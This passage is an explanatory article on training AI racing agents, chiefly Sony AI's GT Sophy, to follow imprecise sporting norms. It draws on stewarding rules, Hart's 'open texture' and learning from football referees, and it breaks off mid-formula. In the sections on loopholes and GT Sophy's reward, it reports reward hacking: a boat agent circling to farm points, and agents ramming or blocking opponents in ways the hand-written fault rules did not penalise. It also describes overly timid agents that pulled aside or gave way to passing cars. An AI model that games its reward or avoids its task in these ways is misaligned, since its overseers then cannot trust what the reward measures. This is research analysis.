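# Teaching AI agents to respect imprecise human norms in competition

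## Sporting norms, the officials who apply them, and why they are hard to teach a machine

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour. People uphold it through approval, disapproval or penalties, and often nobody has written it down exactly. An under-specified norm is one whose wording does not settle every case, so someone has to judge. Sport depends on such norms. A racing driver, for example, must fight for position without driving "unfairly", and officials decide afterwards where the limit was. Researchers now build AI agents (programs that choose their own actions) to compete in such settings, often against people. A common way to build an agent is to reward it for winning, which by itself gives it no incentive to compete fairly. Motor racing is a good place to study this problem because it has a detailed rulebook and a governing body that acknowledges in writing that the rulebook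 leaves many incidents undecided.

A recent case comes from the Gran Turismo World Series, the official championship of the PlayStation driving simulator Gran Turismo 7. In the Nations Cup round in Singapore in October 2026, Takuma Miyazono of Japan and Pol Urra of Spain reached the final corner of the last lap together. Their pit strategies had left Miyazono on hard tyres and Urra on quicker soft ones. Miyazono defended the inside, and Urra tried to go round the outside but was "eased wide and into the wall" (Harrison-Lord, 2026, *Gran Turismo World Series Nations Cup*). Urra dropped to third and Miyazono won. The stewards, the officials who review incidents and decide penalties, ultimately judged it hard racing.

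Someone less sympathetic to Miyazono could say of the same incident that Miyazono put a rival into a wall to win. Better video might settle where the two cars were, but not how much room Miyazono owed the other driver.

### Rules, stewards and guidelines

The written rules of motorsport contain many terms that require judgment. In Formula 1 a driver may not leave the track "without a justifiable reason" or drive "unnecessarily slowly". The FIA, the governing body of world motorsport, also forbids "deliberate crowding" of a car beyond the edge of the track and any other "abnormal" change of direction. Stewards make these judgments. Four of them, one a former driver, work each Formula 1 weekend, according to Formula 1's *FIA to introduce full-time stewards in F1 from 2027*. They review what happened, decide who, if anyone, was at fault, and choose a penalty. They can also call it a racing incident,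 in which case nobody is penalised.

In 2022, drivers asked for more clarity on how stewards would read the rules, which led to a set of Driving Standards Guidelines. Medland (2025) reported in *FIA makes F1 driving standards and penalty guidelines public* that the FIA released them only in June 2025, after stewards had used them for years. The FIA amended them again after meeting with drivers in Qatar that November, according to GPblog's *FIA announce new F1 driving and penalty guidelines for 2026 season* (2026).

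The current version, which the FIA (2026) dated 26 February, is almost geometric in places. An attacker (the car trying to overtake) on the inside of a corner has the right to room if its front axle is at least alongside the other car's mirror before and at the apex, the innermost point of a car's line through the corner. It must also be under full control, must not have "dived in", and must, in the stewards' judgment, have taken a reasonable line and been able to finish the move within the track. The test is stricter on the outside, where the attacker's front axle must be ahead of the other car's front axle at the apex. An attacker that passes the test has priority, and the defender (the car trying to stay ahead) must then avoid hitting it or forcing it off. If Formula 1's test had governed the Singapore race, officials would first have had to establish whose axle was ahead at the apex.

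A programmer could easily code that, but much of the rest of the document makes it less precise. The FIA notes that the apex may vary with the racing line and the corner, and on long curves with several apexes or none, the stewards take each case on its merits. They also look at how the whole situation developed. The FIA gives ten example questions for this, including whether the manoeuvre was late or "optimistic", what the drivers could reasonably see, know or anticipate, and how old the tyres were. Another is whether either driver released the brakes to gain priority, which suggests that drivers have already found a way to get an axle to the right place at the right moment without making a proper overtaking move.

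The guidelines are most exact about situations in which nobody is fighting for position. A driver who passes a single yellow flag, which warns of danger ahead, can show that he slowed down by taking at least 5% longer through that sector than on earlier laps, or at least 15% longer for a double yellow flag. These percentages are only one accepted way of proving it. A slower car that is about to be lapped almost certainly commits a breach if it holds up the faster car past eight consecutive light panels. The guidelines are not binding, and the notice with which the FIA (2026) released them in March describes them as "of no regulatory value". Even so, in April the FIA produced guidelines for all circuit racing, from grassroots to world championships, according to Jamaica Motorsports (2026).

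The Mexico City Grand Prix is a fair test of how far extra wording helps. In 2025, four cars went into Turn 1 side by side, and a fifth of the grid cut the corner (Suttill, 2026, *F1's attempt to prevent a repeat of Mexico Turn 1 antics*). George Russell, who was just behind, was furious that three drivers could skip the corner, keep their places and escape punishment. So before the 2026 race, the stewards issued a clarification. On the first lap, and on the first lap after a restart, they would by default treat every car in Turns 1 to 6 as both attacking and defending. A driver who left the track there and stayed ahead of a close follower might count as having gained a lasting advantage, unless he gave the place back by Turn 4 or Turn 12, depending on where he went off.

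That same day, Charles Leclerc went off the track while fighting his Ferrari team-mate Lewis Hamilton on the opening lap and decided not to give the position back. *Leclerc reflects on Lap 1 battle with Hamilton, rules of engagement* (Jash, 2026) reports that he finished fourth and received a five-second penalty. The stewards explained their reasoning, and by the next morning an article had appeared under the headline *Charles Leclerc’s controversial Mexico GP penalty explained* (2026).

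On 19 November the FIA then announced a department of 12 to 15 full-time stewards, which it will phase in from 2027 to make decisions more consistent. A week later most of the drivers met stewards in Qatar to go over the year's penalties. Kimi Antonelli, who drives for Mercedes, came away thinking that the guidelines did not really need to change. He told reporters that some cases are so borderline that it is too hard to establish who is at fault, and that stewards should leave those as racing incidents (Walsh, 2026, *F1 drivers share details of crunch meeting over in-race penalties*). He was asking officials to admit that some questions have no answer, rather than asking for sharper rules.

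### Open texture and the ethos of games

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why even more precise rules leave some cases unsettled. A rule against taking vehicles into a park clearly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how a general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe where competent speakers can disagree about whether it applies. Rule-makers cannot eliminate the fringe because they do not foresee every combination of circumstances, and until a case like the toy car arises, they have not decided how to weigh quiet in the park against children's enjoyment.

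Racing rules can remain open to interpretation even when officials make them more specific. When the FIA replaces "fairly" with "front axle alongside the mirror at the apex", people argue instead about where the apex was. The Mexico clarification depends on whether a following car was in "close proximity", and the stewards who wrote it kept that judgement for themselves.

Hart argued that an official scorer's ruling can be final and still be wrong, because players and scorer share a standard that is clear enough in most cases. He contrasted this with an invented game, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer announces. The distinction matters for machine learning because an agent that learns from officials' rulings also learns their mistakes. Researchers who have measured how often football referees disagree with one another have found that the standard behind the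 rulings can be hard to recover.

In "The Ethos of Games" (1981), Fred D'Agostino examined the gap between what a game's rules forbid and what everybody lets pass. He pointed to basketball, where the rules forbid most physical contact but players and officials tolerate a good deal of it. He used "ethos" to mean the unofficial conventions by which people apply a game's formal rules in actual play. On this account, only some of the conduct that breaks the rules is unacceptable to the participants.

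The professional foul is a hard case for this idea. A player deliberately breaks a rule because the penalty does less harm to the team than what the foul prevents. In the 1980 FA Cup final, Arsenal's Willie Young tripped West Ham's 17-year-old Paul Allen, who was clear on goal, and the referee showed Young a yellow card. One strict view, which philosophers of sport associate with Bernard Suits, is that the rules define the game, so a player who knowingly breaks them has stopped playing it. That seems wrong as a description, since nobody thinks the final ended when Young tripped Allen. D'Agostino's account is better because it makes the foul's status depend on what footballers accepted at the time, but it also seems to make any practice acceptable once enough people do it. Warren Fraleigh argued in 1982 that the "good" foul is not good, however common, because opponents have agreed to a contest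 within the rules. Football's lawmakers eventually moved towards his view, and since 1990 the laws have made it a sending-off offence to foul an opponent who has an obvious chance to score.

An ethos describes how people play, and they can still argue about whether they should play that way. Russell did so when he objected that cutting Turn 1 on the opening lap had gone unpunished, and a year later the stewards wrote his position into their instructions. An agent trained to copy how people actually compete will also copy the fouls that were tolerated when the data was recorded.

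### What a learning agent has to go on

Most racing agents that learn at all learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each moment the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Engineers write the formula that produces this number, the reward function. A very simple one for racing might give a point for every metre of progress and take some away for leaving the track. The agent's policy is the learned rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to make the total of future rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

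r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Gran Turismo Sophy, the Sony AI agent that beat top human players of an earlier Gran Turismo game in 2021, chose a steering and a speed command this way ten times a second (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*).

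An agent of this type never reads the rulebook, so it can learn its designers' norms only through the reward or the situations it meets in training. This creates loopholes, which are behaviours that score well under the reward function but break the norm it was meant to express. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known example, also from a racing game. They had trained an agent on the boat race CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. Players get points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

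Human drivers who release the brakes to get an axle ahead at the apex are exploiting the guidelines much as an agent exploits a loophole. A professional foul is less similar, because Willie Young knew which rule he was breaking and took his yellow card. An agent that exploits a loophole receives no penalty, and nothing in its training marks what it did as a breach.

Games such as chess and Go, which were early successes for reinforcement learning, are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Manners matter in racing because two drivers can both lose from one contact. The first two races of the 2021 match between Gran Turismo Sophy and human drivers awarded 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the eight places. The cars in first and second earn 18 points between them, whichever is ahead. If they collide and drop to the last two places, they earn 3, and the other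 six cars gain 15 between them. The total over the whole field never changes, but any two cars that are fighting for position have a common interest in not wrecking each other, even as they compete to finish ahead. A situation like this, in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, is called a mixed-motive setting.

Wurman and colleagues also note that in racing, unlike in chess, one driver's poor choice can bring a penalty on another. If the car ahead brakes too early and the car behind runs into it, the stewards may well punish the driver behind.

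### Four difficulties

The agent gets no signal that tells it a foul has occurred. Gran Turismo sends it a flag whenever cars touch, but the flag does not indicate whether anyone deserved a penalty. Contact is therefore only a proxy for the stewards' judgement, and it errs in both directions. Small unintentional bumps trigger the flag, though they are common in racing and stewards accept them. A driver can also crowd a rival off the road without touching him, which triggers no flag. Real verdicts come late and are scarce. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in a ten-minute race, in which stewards might rule on two or three incidents.

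Fault also depends on context, and sometimes on consequences. The FIA's ten questions cover the camber of the road, the state of the tyres and what each driver could have expected, which is too much for a short formula. People disagree about whether the damage should count. Gran Turismo's stewards consider how a contact affects the immediate future of the cars involved, according to Wurman and colleagues. In Formula 1, Franco Colapinto took Lando Norris and Pierre Gasly out of the 2026 Azerbaijan Grand Prix and received a ten-second penalty. Elizalde (2026), in *F1's penalty system is falling short. Here's how to fix it*, accepted that the stewards had applied the rules correctly but asked whether a crash that removes two other cars should carry a heavier penalty. An engineer who writes a reward function has to decide. Penalising a tap that spins a rival more than an identical tap that does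 no harm punishes the agent for bad luck, but penalising both equally departs from the way some stewards judge.

Competition also rewards driving up to the limit. The FIA's stated aims include hard racing as well as safe and fair racing, and it wants to encourage overtaking, so an agent that always gives way fails the norm too. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how drivers who are too aggressive get penalties and drivers who are too polite lose. Some invented numbers show why a fixed penalty does not resolve this dilemma. Suppose a lunge down the inside always gains a place worth 10 points of reward, and contact loses 50. The lunge then raises the expected reward whenever the chance of contact is below 20%, so a well-trained agent will always take it at 19%. If contact loses 500 points instead, the threshold falls to 2%, and the agent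 also gives up passes that any steward would applaud. In both cases the agent is only weighing the penalty against the gain. A human driver who decides that a place on the track is worth more than a five-second penalty is making the same calculation, but he also has to face the other drivers afterwards.

Whether a move is reasonable depends on how the other drivers behave. Following another car closely into a corner is fine if its driver brakes where everyone brakes, but reckless if the driver is a nervous beginner. Stewards allow for this when they ask what a driver could have anticipated. The FIA wants them to be stricter in junior categories, where less experience makes accidents more likely, so a move that is acceptable in Formula 1 can be punished two levels below. An agent learns what to expect from the rivals it meets in training, called its opponent population. Often these are copies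 or earlier versions of itself (self-play), and a copy brakes where the agent would. A human may brake a fraction of a second sooner, and an agent that has only followed its copies will then hit the car from behind.

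## Gran Turismo Sophy: teaching racing etiquette with penalties and practice opponents

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, learned to drive fast long before it could race acceptably against people. Sony AI began the project in 2020 with about a dozen engineers and researchers. Wurman and colleagues found that after a day or two of training on the PlayStation 4 game Gran Turismo Sport, an agent could lap an empty track faster than 95% of the human players on record. After nine or more further days, it was beating the best of them. In Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy*, the project's leader, Peter Wurman, says that "we all underestimated how hard it would be" to get the sportsmanship right without making the agent too aggressive or too timid, and in 2021 the team built agents with each of these faults.

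### Too timid, then too aggressive

An earlier project on the same game had this problem with penalties for hitting walls. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to drive alone and tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agent either ignored it or braked to a halt and stayed there to avoid hitting anything. They solved this by making the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed, so that a fast crash was penalized much more than a slow scrape.

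Other cars are harder to deal with than walls because they move and can cause collisions themselves. GT Sophy's first reward function penalised the agent for every collision, whoever was to blame. In tests against strong players on the staff of Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent sometimes braked while a rival was passing it, or gave way as soon as one approached. To show more clearly that the penalties caused this, Sony AI trained another agent with very large collision penalties. That agent pulled off to the side of the road, waited for everyone to go by and then drove around alone.

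Avoiding other cars was a good solution to the problem the engineers had set, because an agent penalized for other drivers' mistakes has no other way to protect itself. But it would also have made the agent easy to bully in a race, because any opponent who noticed could have driven straight at it.

The team therefore tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They first considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which driver was at fault, but they had too few labelled collisions. So they wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and their conversations with esports stewards. They tried several versions, but each time training produced an agent that could hit an opponent in some way the rules did not penalise. The more closely they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the agents seemed to stewards and test drivers.

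A rule that assigns blame leaves some collisions unpunished, and an agent with thousands of hours of practice will find them. A human steward who sees a driver repeating a trick can start punishing it, but a hand-written rule stays the same until an engineer notices the problem. Penalizing every collision regardless of fault can be unfair to the agent, but it leaves no unpunished collisions to find.

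Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against Polyphony's racers again. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The racers said officials would throw the agents out of the real event for poor sportsmanship. The engineers had a week to change the reward, train a new batch of agents and pick the best.

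### What the repaired reward penalised

They went back to penalising every collision, but lightly, and added larger penalties for the clearest offences. These sat alongside terms that had little to do with etiquette. The agent earned reward for each metre of progress along the track and lost some for leaving the course or hitting a wall. It also received a passing bonus, because with the progress reward alone it learned to sit safely behind any opponent who was fast enough. Before weighting, the bonus at each step is

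passing bonus = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)

Here dᵢ is the distance in metres along the track from the agent to rival i, positive when the rival is ahead, and dᵢ′ is that distance a tenth of a second later. The sum covers only rivals who are at most 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind at either moment. Closing from 10 metres behind a rival to 8 earns 2 points, and dropping back to 10 loses them, so the agent cannot build up points by passing the same car repeatedly.

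The three collision penalties are:

- any-collision penalty = −1 if the agent is in contact with another car, otherwise 0
- rear-end penalty = −Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖²
- unsporting-collision penalty = −1 if the contact meets a further test, otherwise 0

In the rear-end penalty, cᵢ is 1 if the agent has hit rival i, and aᵢ is 1 if that rival is ahead; otherwise each is 0. The last part is the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. The unsporting-collision penalty applies when the agent runs into the back of a rival or sideswipes one on a straight. It also applies to any collision in a curve, unless a rival ran into the back of the agent. The team used this penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars exceed 300 km/h and raising the any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid.

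The flat penalty matters because of that last exception. An agent that braked hard in the middle of a corner, causing the car behind to hit it, would escape the other two penalties but still incur the flat any-collision penalty. The selective penalties allowed the engineers to keep the flat one small.

These penalties don't reproduce a steward's judgement of fault. The rear-end penalty applies if the rival is ahead by any margin, even if the rival has just swerved in front of the agent. No reward term covers crowding a rival off the road without contact. The passing bonus also gives the agent a reason to block, because it loses points when a rival gains on it.

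### Two sums

The engineers multiplied each term by a weight, which they tuned by hand for each track. The example weights below come from a later agent with a similar reward, and are not the 2021 weights. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) used a weight of 1 for progress, 3 for the passing bonus, 6 for any contact with a car and 0.5 for the squared difference in speed.

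If speeds are in metres per second and contact lasts a single step, an agent that hits the car ahead while moving 3 metres per second faster gets a speed penalty of 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 points. At 6 metres per second faster, the speed penalty is 18 points. Doubling the closing speed quadruples both the speed penalty and the energy of the impact. Adding the flat 6 points for any contact brings the totals to 10.5 and 24. Below a closing speed of about 3.5 metres per second, or 12 km/h, the flat penalty is the larger part of the total.

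Now suppose that a pass would take the agent from 5 metres behind a rival to 5 metres ahead. At 3 points a metre, success is worth 30. Contact happens with probability p, at 6 metres per second, and leaves the cars in the order they were in. The attempt pays on average if

30(1 − p) − 24p > 0

which is true whenever p is below 30/54, or about 56%. If the engineers raise the flat penalty from 6 to 600, contact costs 618 points and the threshold falls to 30/648, which is under 5%. Few passes between evenly matched drivers are that safe, so the agent stops attempting them.

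The 56% threshold assumes that contact leaves both cars where they were, which it rarely does. If the agent spins and the rival gets 40 metres ahead, the passing bonus takes away another 105 points and the threshold drops to about 19%, so the agent has an incentive to avoid collisions that hurt it. If the rival spins instead and the agent comes out 20 metres ahead, the bonus adds 75 points against a penalty of 24. On these numbers, the agent gains from a tap that spins only the other car, which is the kind of collision stewards care about most.

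Experiments on the newer Gran Turismo 7 confirm that the balance between these weights shapes how an agent drives. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) compared agents whose default reward weighted overtaking and collisions equally, at 0.5 each. They then fitted new weights to 118 human preferences between pairs of recorded drives. Their method raised the overtaking weight to 2.7 and cut the collision weight almost to zero when the preferences favoured aggressive driving, and set overtaking to zero and collisions to 2.4 when they favoured timid driving.

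The agents then started last and chased 19 of the game's built-in drivers for three laps, in each of 552 cars. The aggressive agents collided significantly more than the default ones but did not finish significantly higher, as heavy contact and trips off the track could cancel out their gains. The timid agents collided less, attempted fewer passes and finished lower. "Aggressive" here meant more collisions and more time off the track, so the study shows that changing the weights can change those measures, but it did not include human judgments of whether the driving was fair.

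GT Sophy was very timid at first under a penalty for every contact, but it could later race under one because its driving in traffic had improved. In the same calculation, a better driver has a lower p for the same pass, so the same penalty rules out fewer passes. Part of the improvement came from giving the agent more information about the other cars. An early version measured distances along virtual rays, as a laser scanner does, which left blind spots and gave no direct measure of a rival's speed. A later version divided the area around the car into cells, but a small movement across a cell's edge could abruptly change the agent's estimates. The final version listed nearby cars in order, ahead and behind, with their positions, velocities and accelerations. Larger neural networks and a better learning algorithm also helped.

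### The first event, July 2021

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of Japan's best Gran Turismo players: Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu. The three races were 4, 6 and 7 laps long, according to the official Gran Turismo site, and the last, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans won by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy took first place in two of the races but struggled in traffic at Sarthe.

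Officials gave the agents two collision infractions and a warning, and the humans one infraction. They did not disqualify the agents, although a disqualification had seemed likely a week earlier.

However, in the published *Peer Review File* for the project's *Nature* paper, the team told the referees that the July agent was timid around other cars. At Sarthe, it once slowed down and moved over to let Yamanaka pass. It also started races badly and could not use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead. Yet the agents still collected more penalties than the humans did. A driver can give way unnecessarily and still hit other cars, so timidity and aggression are not simply two ends of one scale, as they are usually described.

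### Who the agent practised against

Self-play had greatly improved earlier game-playing programs, but it left GT Sophy unprepared for people who brake early. If every car in training brakes where the agent expects, this dangerous situation rarely comes up, so no collision penalty can fully correct the problem.

The team instead used a mix of the game's slower built-in drivers and agents chosen from earlier experiments. The July version had trained against opponents slightly worse than the human drivers it was about to meet. One referee, J. Christian Gerdes, who works on full-size automated race cars, noticed it trying to pass on the outside at the end of a straight. He thought the move might work against a novice, but Yamanaka defended against it easily. The team replied that the weaker training opponents might well be the reason, and gave the October version better ones.

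Some skills can be practised only when a rival does something particular, so a good mix of rivals isn't enough. To practise a slingshot pass, the agent has to be in another car's slipstream on a long straight, which might happen a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The engineers worked with a retired competitive player to list the situations likely to decide a race on each track, and started many training runs from them. For slipstream practice, they used simple controllers that kept the car in front on a chosen line.

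After the 2021 events, the team measured how much the practice opponents and the penalties had each contributed. It ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, and trained five agents from scratch for each condition. Four copies of each agent raced as a team against four copies of the October GT Sophy in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. A team score of 19.5 is a tie. The team also counted "questionable collisions", which Wurman and colleagues call a rough indication of possible penalties.

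| What the team changed | Team score | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mixed opponents, all penalties) | Best of the three opponent populations | Fewest questionable collisions of the three |
| Only built-in drivers as opponents | Middling | Many questionable collisions |
| Only accident-prone agents as opponents | Not very competitive | Avoided other cars |
| Some or all collision penalties removed | Not the point of the test | Notably more aggressive; stewards and test drivers judged it much too unsportsmanlike |

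Agents that trained only against built-in drivers had not seen enough variety to cope with other opponents. Agents that trained against accident-prone rivals learned that being near another car usually ends in a collision, so they kept their distance. Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated bad experiences one cannot control. The reward function had not changed, so the opponents alone had made these agents timid.

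The *Nature* paper describes the agents that raced only against built-in drivers as "too aggressive", while Sony AI's later account attributes their collisions to inexperience with other kinds of driver. Aggression and inexperience are different faults in a person, but counting collisions doesn't show which one caused them.

### People chose the agent that raced

Even after the agents had stopped improving overall in training, each new version was a little better at some things and worse at others. A version might get better at slipstream passes but worse at a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. The engineers saved thousands of versions and had to choose which to race.

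A program first kept the candidates with the best trade-offs between lap time, collisions and trips off the course. These went through a set of test scenarios. A human committee then studied a ranked spreadsheet, plots and videos, and picked a few that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved. Those raced one another in a tournament, and the committee chose again, looking for candidates with a good chance of winning with few penalties. Finally, the remaining candidates raced against test drivers at Polyphony, whose impressions counted in the decision.

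The start at Sarthe needed a separate solution because all eight cars accelerate from a standstill and arrive together at the first chicane. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when humans were in the group. The team tried many rewards before its test drivers accepted a version that did not give up too many places at the start. In October, GT Sophy used this starting policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The engineers had in effect built in a rule of etiquette that drivers should be more careful on the first part of the first lap. Formula 1's stewards did something similar for the opening corners in Mexico in 2026.

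### The rematch, October 2021

The two sides met again on 21 October with the same drivers, cars and tracks. GT Sophy now had a larger network, small changes to its reward, and better training scenarios and practice opponents. It finished first and second in every race and won by 104 points to 52.

| | 2 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Team score, GT Sophy to humans | 70–86 | 104–52 |
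| Rulings against GT Sophy | 2 collision infractions, 1 warning | 2 penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe |
| Rulings against the humans | 1 collision infraction | 1 penalty and 2 warnings at Sarthe |

The October rulings cover only Sarthe, the race with the most incidents of the three. Both sides also received several smaller penalties there for exceeding track limits. Even with the special starting policy, the GT Sophy car on pole position collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place, but it recovered and won. Straight after the event, the same drivers ran a friendly race at Sarthe in which GT Sophy used the starting policy throughout. The results were similar, so the extra caution seems to have done little harm to its performance.

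Between July and October the agents became much harder to beat. The rulings give no sign that they became cleaner.

### Did it learn sportsmanship?

Wurman has called GT Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport", a phrase repeated in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). The 2021 races are weak evidence for this claim. Each team's four cars had 68 laps to drive per event, and a difference of one or two penalties over that distance could easily be luck. The research team made a similar point about its victory, telling peer reviewers that a single race is not statistically significant, but it added that the October agents consistently beat the July ones in internal tests.

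If a human committee discards the badly behaved versions of the agent, its good manners may be due to the committee rather than the training. One referee complained that human expertise had gone into everything, from the reward to the training opponents to the choice of the final version. The team agreed, and replied that one lesson of the work was that people will have to be involved in building any system that must respect norms nobody has defined precisely.

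In the ablation that compared training opponents, the team used the last version from each training run instead of selecting the best by hand. The agents trained with the normal mix of opponents still scored best and had the fewest questionable collisions, so training had already taught them a good deal of etiquette before any committee saw the results. But the opponents in that test were copies of GT Sophy, and the measure of sportsmanship was the team's own proxy. In its replies to the referees, the team said that its measures of sportsmanship pointed in the right direction and that the criteria remained subjective.

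Another referee thought the discussion of etiquette amounted to saying that certain collisions are not allowed. The team objected that racing does allow some collisions, depending on context. That is true of racing, but the reward the team used is closer to the referee's description, because it assigns a penalty to each of a few types of contact. It does not include the context a steward would consider, such as what the other driver could see or whether the contact ruined his race.

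The team tried repeatedly to model fault but gave up the more exact versions because agents exploited them. The unsporting-collision penalty still includes a rough judgement of who caused a collision. Later engineers returned to the problem. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of rewards written by language models, lists the reward terms of a more recent GT Sophy, which include "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". They also include a constant penalty for any collision with another car, the safeguard kept from that week in 2021.

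Some of the remaining breaches look more like impatience than aggression. GT Sophy discounted later rewards by a factor (γ) of 0.9896 per step, so at ten steps a second, a reward loses half its value in about 6.6 seconds. A much safer pass half a lap later is therefore worth almost nothing compared with a risky pass now. The team saw the agent try to overtake in the final chicane at Sarthe and get a penalty, although it was fast enough to pass later. The engineers had already switched off the passing bonus in that chicane and doubled the penalty for leaving the track there. GT Sophy also fought to pass opponents who would soon have had to slow down to serve a penalty.

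GT Sophy also did not account for what other drivers could see. It knew the positions of the cars behind it as precisely as those of the cars in front, and so did the opponents it trained against. Wurman and colleagues point out that it therefore never learned to take advantage of human blind spots. For the same reason, it had no opportunity to learn to allow for them, as a considerate driver does when driving alongside someone who may not have noticed the car.

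The project established that the engineers could substantially change an agent's conduct in a week, and that experienced drivers could notice the difference. A much better test of the agent's sportsmanship would be to have stewards judge a large number of incidents without knowing which car it was driving.

### The versions on sale

Sony AI and Polyphony released GT Sophy to the public in February 2023, on four circuits in Gran Turismo 7. Version 2.0 followed in November as a permanent part of the game, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players choose among 19 tracks and adjust the cars and the rate of tyre wear. Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 as part of a paid extension, the Power Pack.

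Descriptions of how these versions behave come from the companies that sell them. Sony AI writes that it trained version 2.1 for greater "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament", and that Polyphony considers 3.0 its most authentic AI racing so far. Sony AI's account includes no collision rates or stewards' verdicts for any of these versions. The aim had also changed, because a commercial opponent has to give both beginners and experts an enjoyable race, and beginners brake in much less predictable places than Miyazono does.

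More recent research makes an agent's aggressiveness adjustable. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Sarthe with two settings, in metres, for how far it stays from opponents lengthways and sideways. It learned to drive more than 500 cars on nine types of tyre. A designer could use such settings to make the agent give novices more room than champions, much as the FIA wants stewards to be stricter in junior racing. Someone still has to decide how many metres are fair, and a fixed distance stays the same whether or not the other driver has left a gap on purpose.

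### An agent that drives by sight

The 2021 agent received exact positions from the game, which a real car would not have. Lee and colleagues built an agent that drives using a small forward-facing camera image, 64 by 64 pixels, and sensors in its own car. A memory in its network keeps track of opponents that have left the picture. During training, a second network used exact positions to score the agent's actions, but the driving network did not receive them. The camera image helps in close racing because it shows which way opponents are facing. The original GT Sophy lacked this information because it treated each opponent as a point.

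The agent started last of 20 and raced four laps against the game's built-in drivers on three tracks, using one car per track. It regularly won. To assess its etiquette, the team compared its total time in contact with other cars to that of three drivers: a skilled amateur, the former world champion Mikail Hizal, and a GT Sophy that had also trained only against built-in drivers. At Sarthe, the new agent spent more time in contact than Hizal did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the crowded first corner, where most of the collisions occur. GT Sophy, which had exact information, had less contact there than the new agent.

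Contact time is easy to measure but is a poor guide to blame. A long, gentle rub along a straight counts for more than a short tap that sends someone into the wall. The reward penalised fast impacts more heavily, but the test did not distinguish them from slow ones. The standard was also lenient. Lee and colleagues chose the version with the largest winning margin among those with less contact time than in Hizal's worst attempt, and Hizal had only three attempts on each track.

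The agent raced only built-in drivers in both training and testing. In the 2021 ablations, agents trained only against built-in drivers had many questionable collisions when they raced other opponents. Lee and colleagues left races against top human players for future work.

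## Football fouls: learning from referees' decisions

Sony AI's engineers wanted to train a program to tell which driver had caused a collision, but they had too few labelled examples. Football has thousands, because referees stop every professional match many times for fouls. Broadcasters often replay the incidents from other angles. If a program could learn the referees' standard from this footage, engineers would not have to write it down.

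In 2023, researchers at the University of Liège in Belgium and KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced such a program, the Video Assistant Referee System (VARS). It is named after the video assistant referee (VAR), the team of officials who have checked decisions on screen in professional leagues since 2016. Most leagues cannot afford such a team, and the researchers hope VARS will give referees in those leagues similar help.

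### One referee's labels

To train the system in *VARS*, Held, Cioppa and colleagues (2023) collected 3,901 incidents from 500 matches in Europe's main leagues between 2014 and 2017. Each incident comes with a five-second clip from the live broadcast and at least one replay. The team cut the clips to leave out the referee's decision, so that a program could not just detect a yellow card. One professional referee with experience of more than 300 matches then labelled every incident without knowing the original decision. The labels give the type of foul, such as a tackle, push or elbow, and whether it deserved no card, a yellow card or a red card, if it was a foul at all.

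In all 3,901 incidents, the referee on the pitch had given a foul. The annotator thought about one in ten of these decisions was wrong. The collection therefore includes some fair contact that looked like a foul, but no ordinary clean tackles and no fouls that the referee missed.

The annotator could also mark an incident as "between" if foul and no foul were equally valid decisions, or "borderline" if either of two sanctions would have been right. About 3% of incidents were "between", and about 17% of the severity labels were "borderline". Held and colleagues left all of these out when they trained VARS to choose a sanction. In Hart's terms, they kept the core of settled cases and dropped much of the fringe, where an agent that competes up to the limit of what is allowed would often operate.

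### From camera views to a card

*Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2024) presents the improved version of VARS. The system takes 16 frames from each camera view, covering about one second around the moment of contact. A neural network already trained to recognise everyday human actions turns each view into a list of numbers that describes what is visible and how it moves.

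VARS then has to combine the views, and some are more useful than others. It computes a similarity sᵢⱼ between every pair of views i and j, replaces negative values with zero, and gives each view the weight

aᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σₖ Σⱼ sₖⱼ

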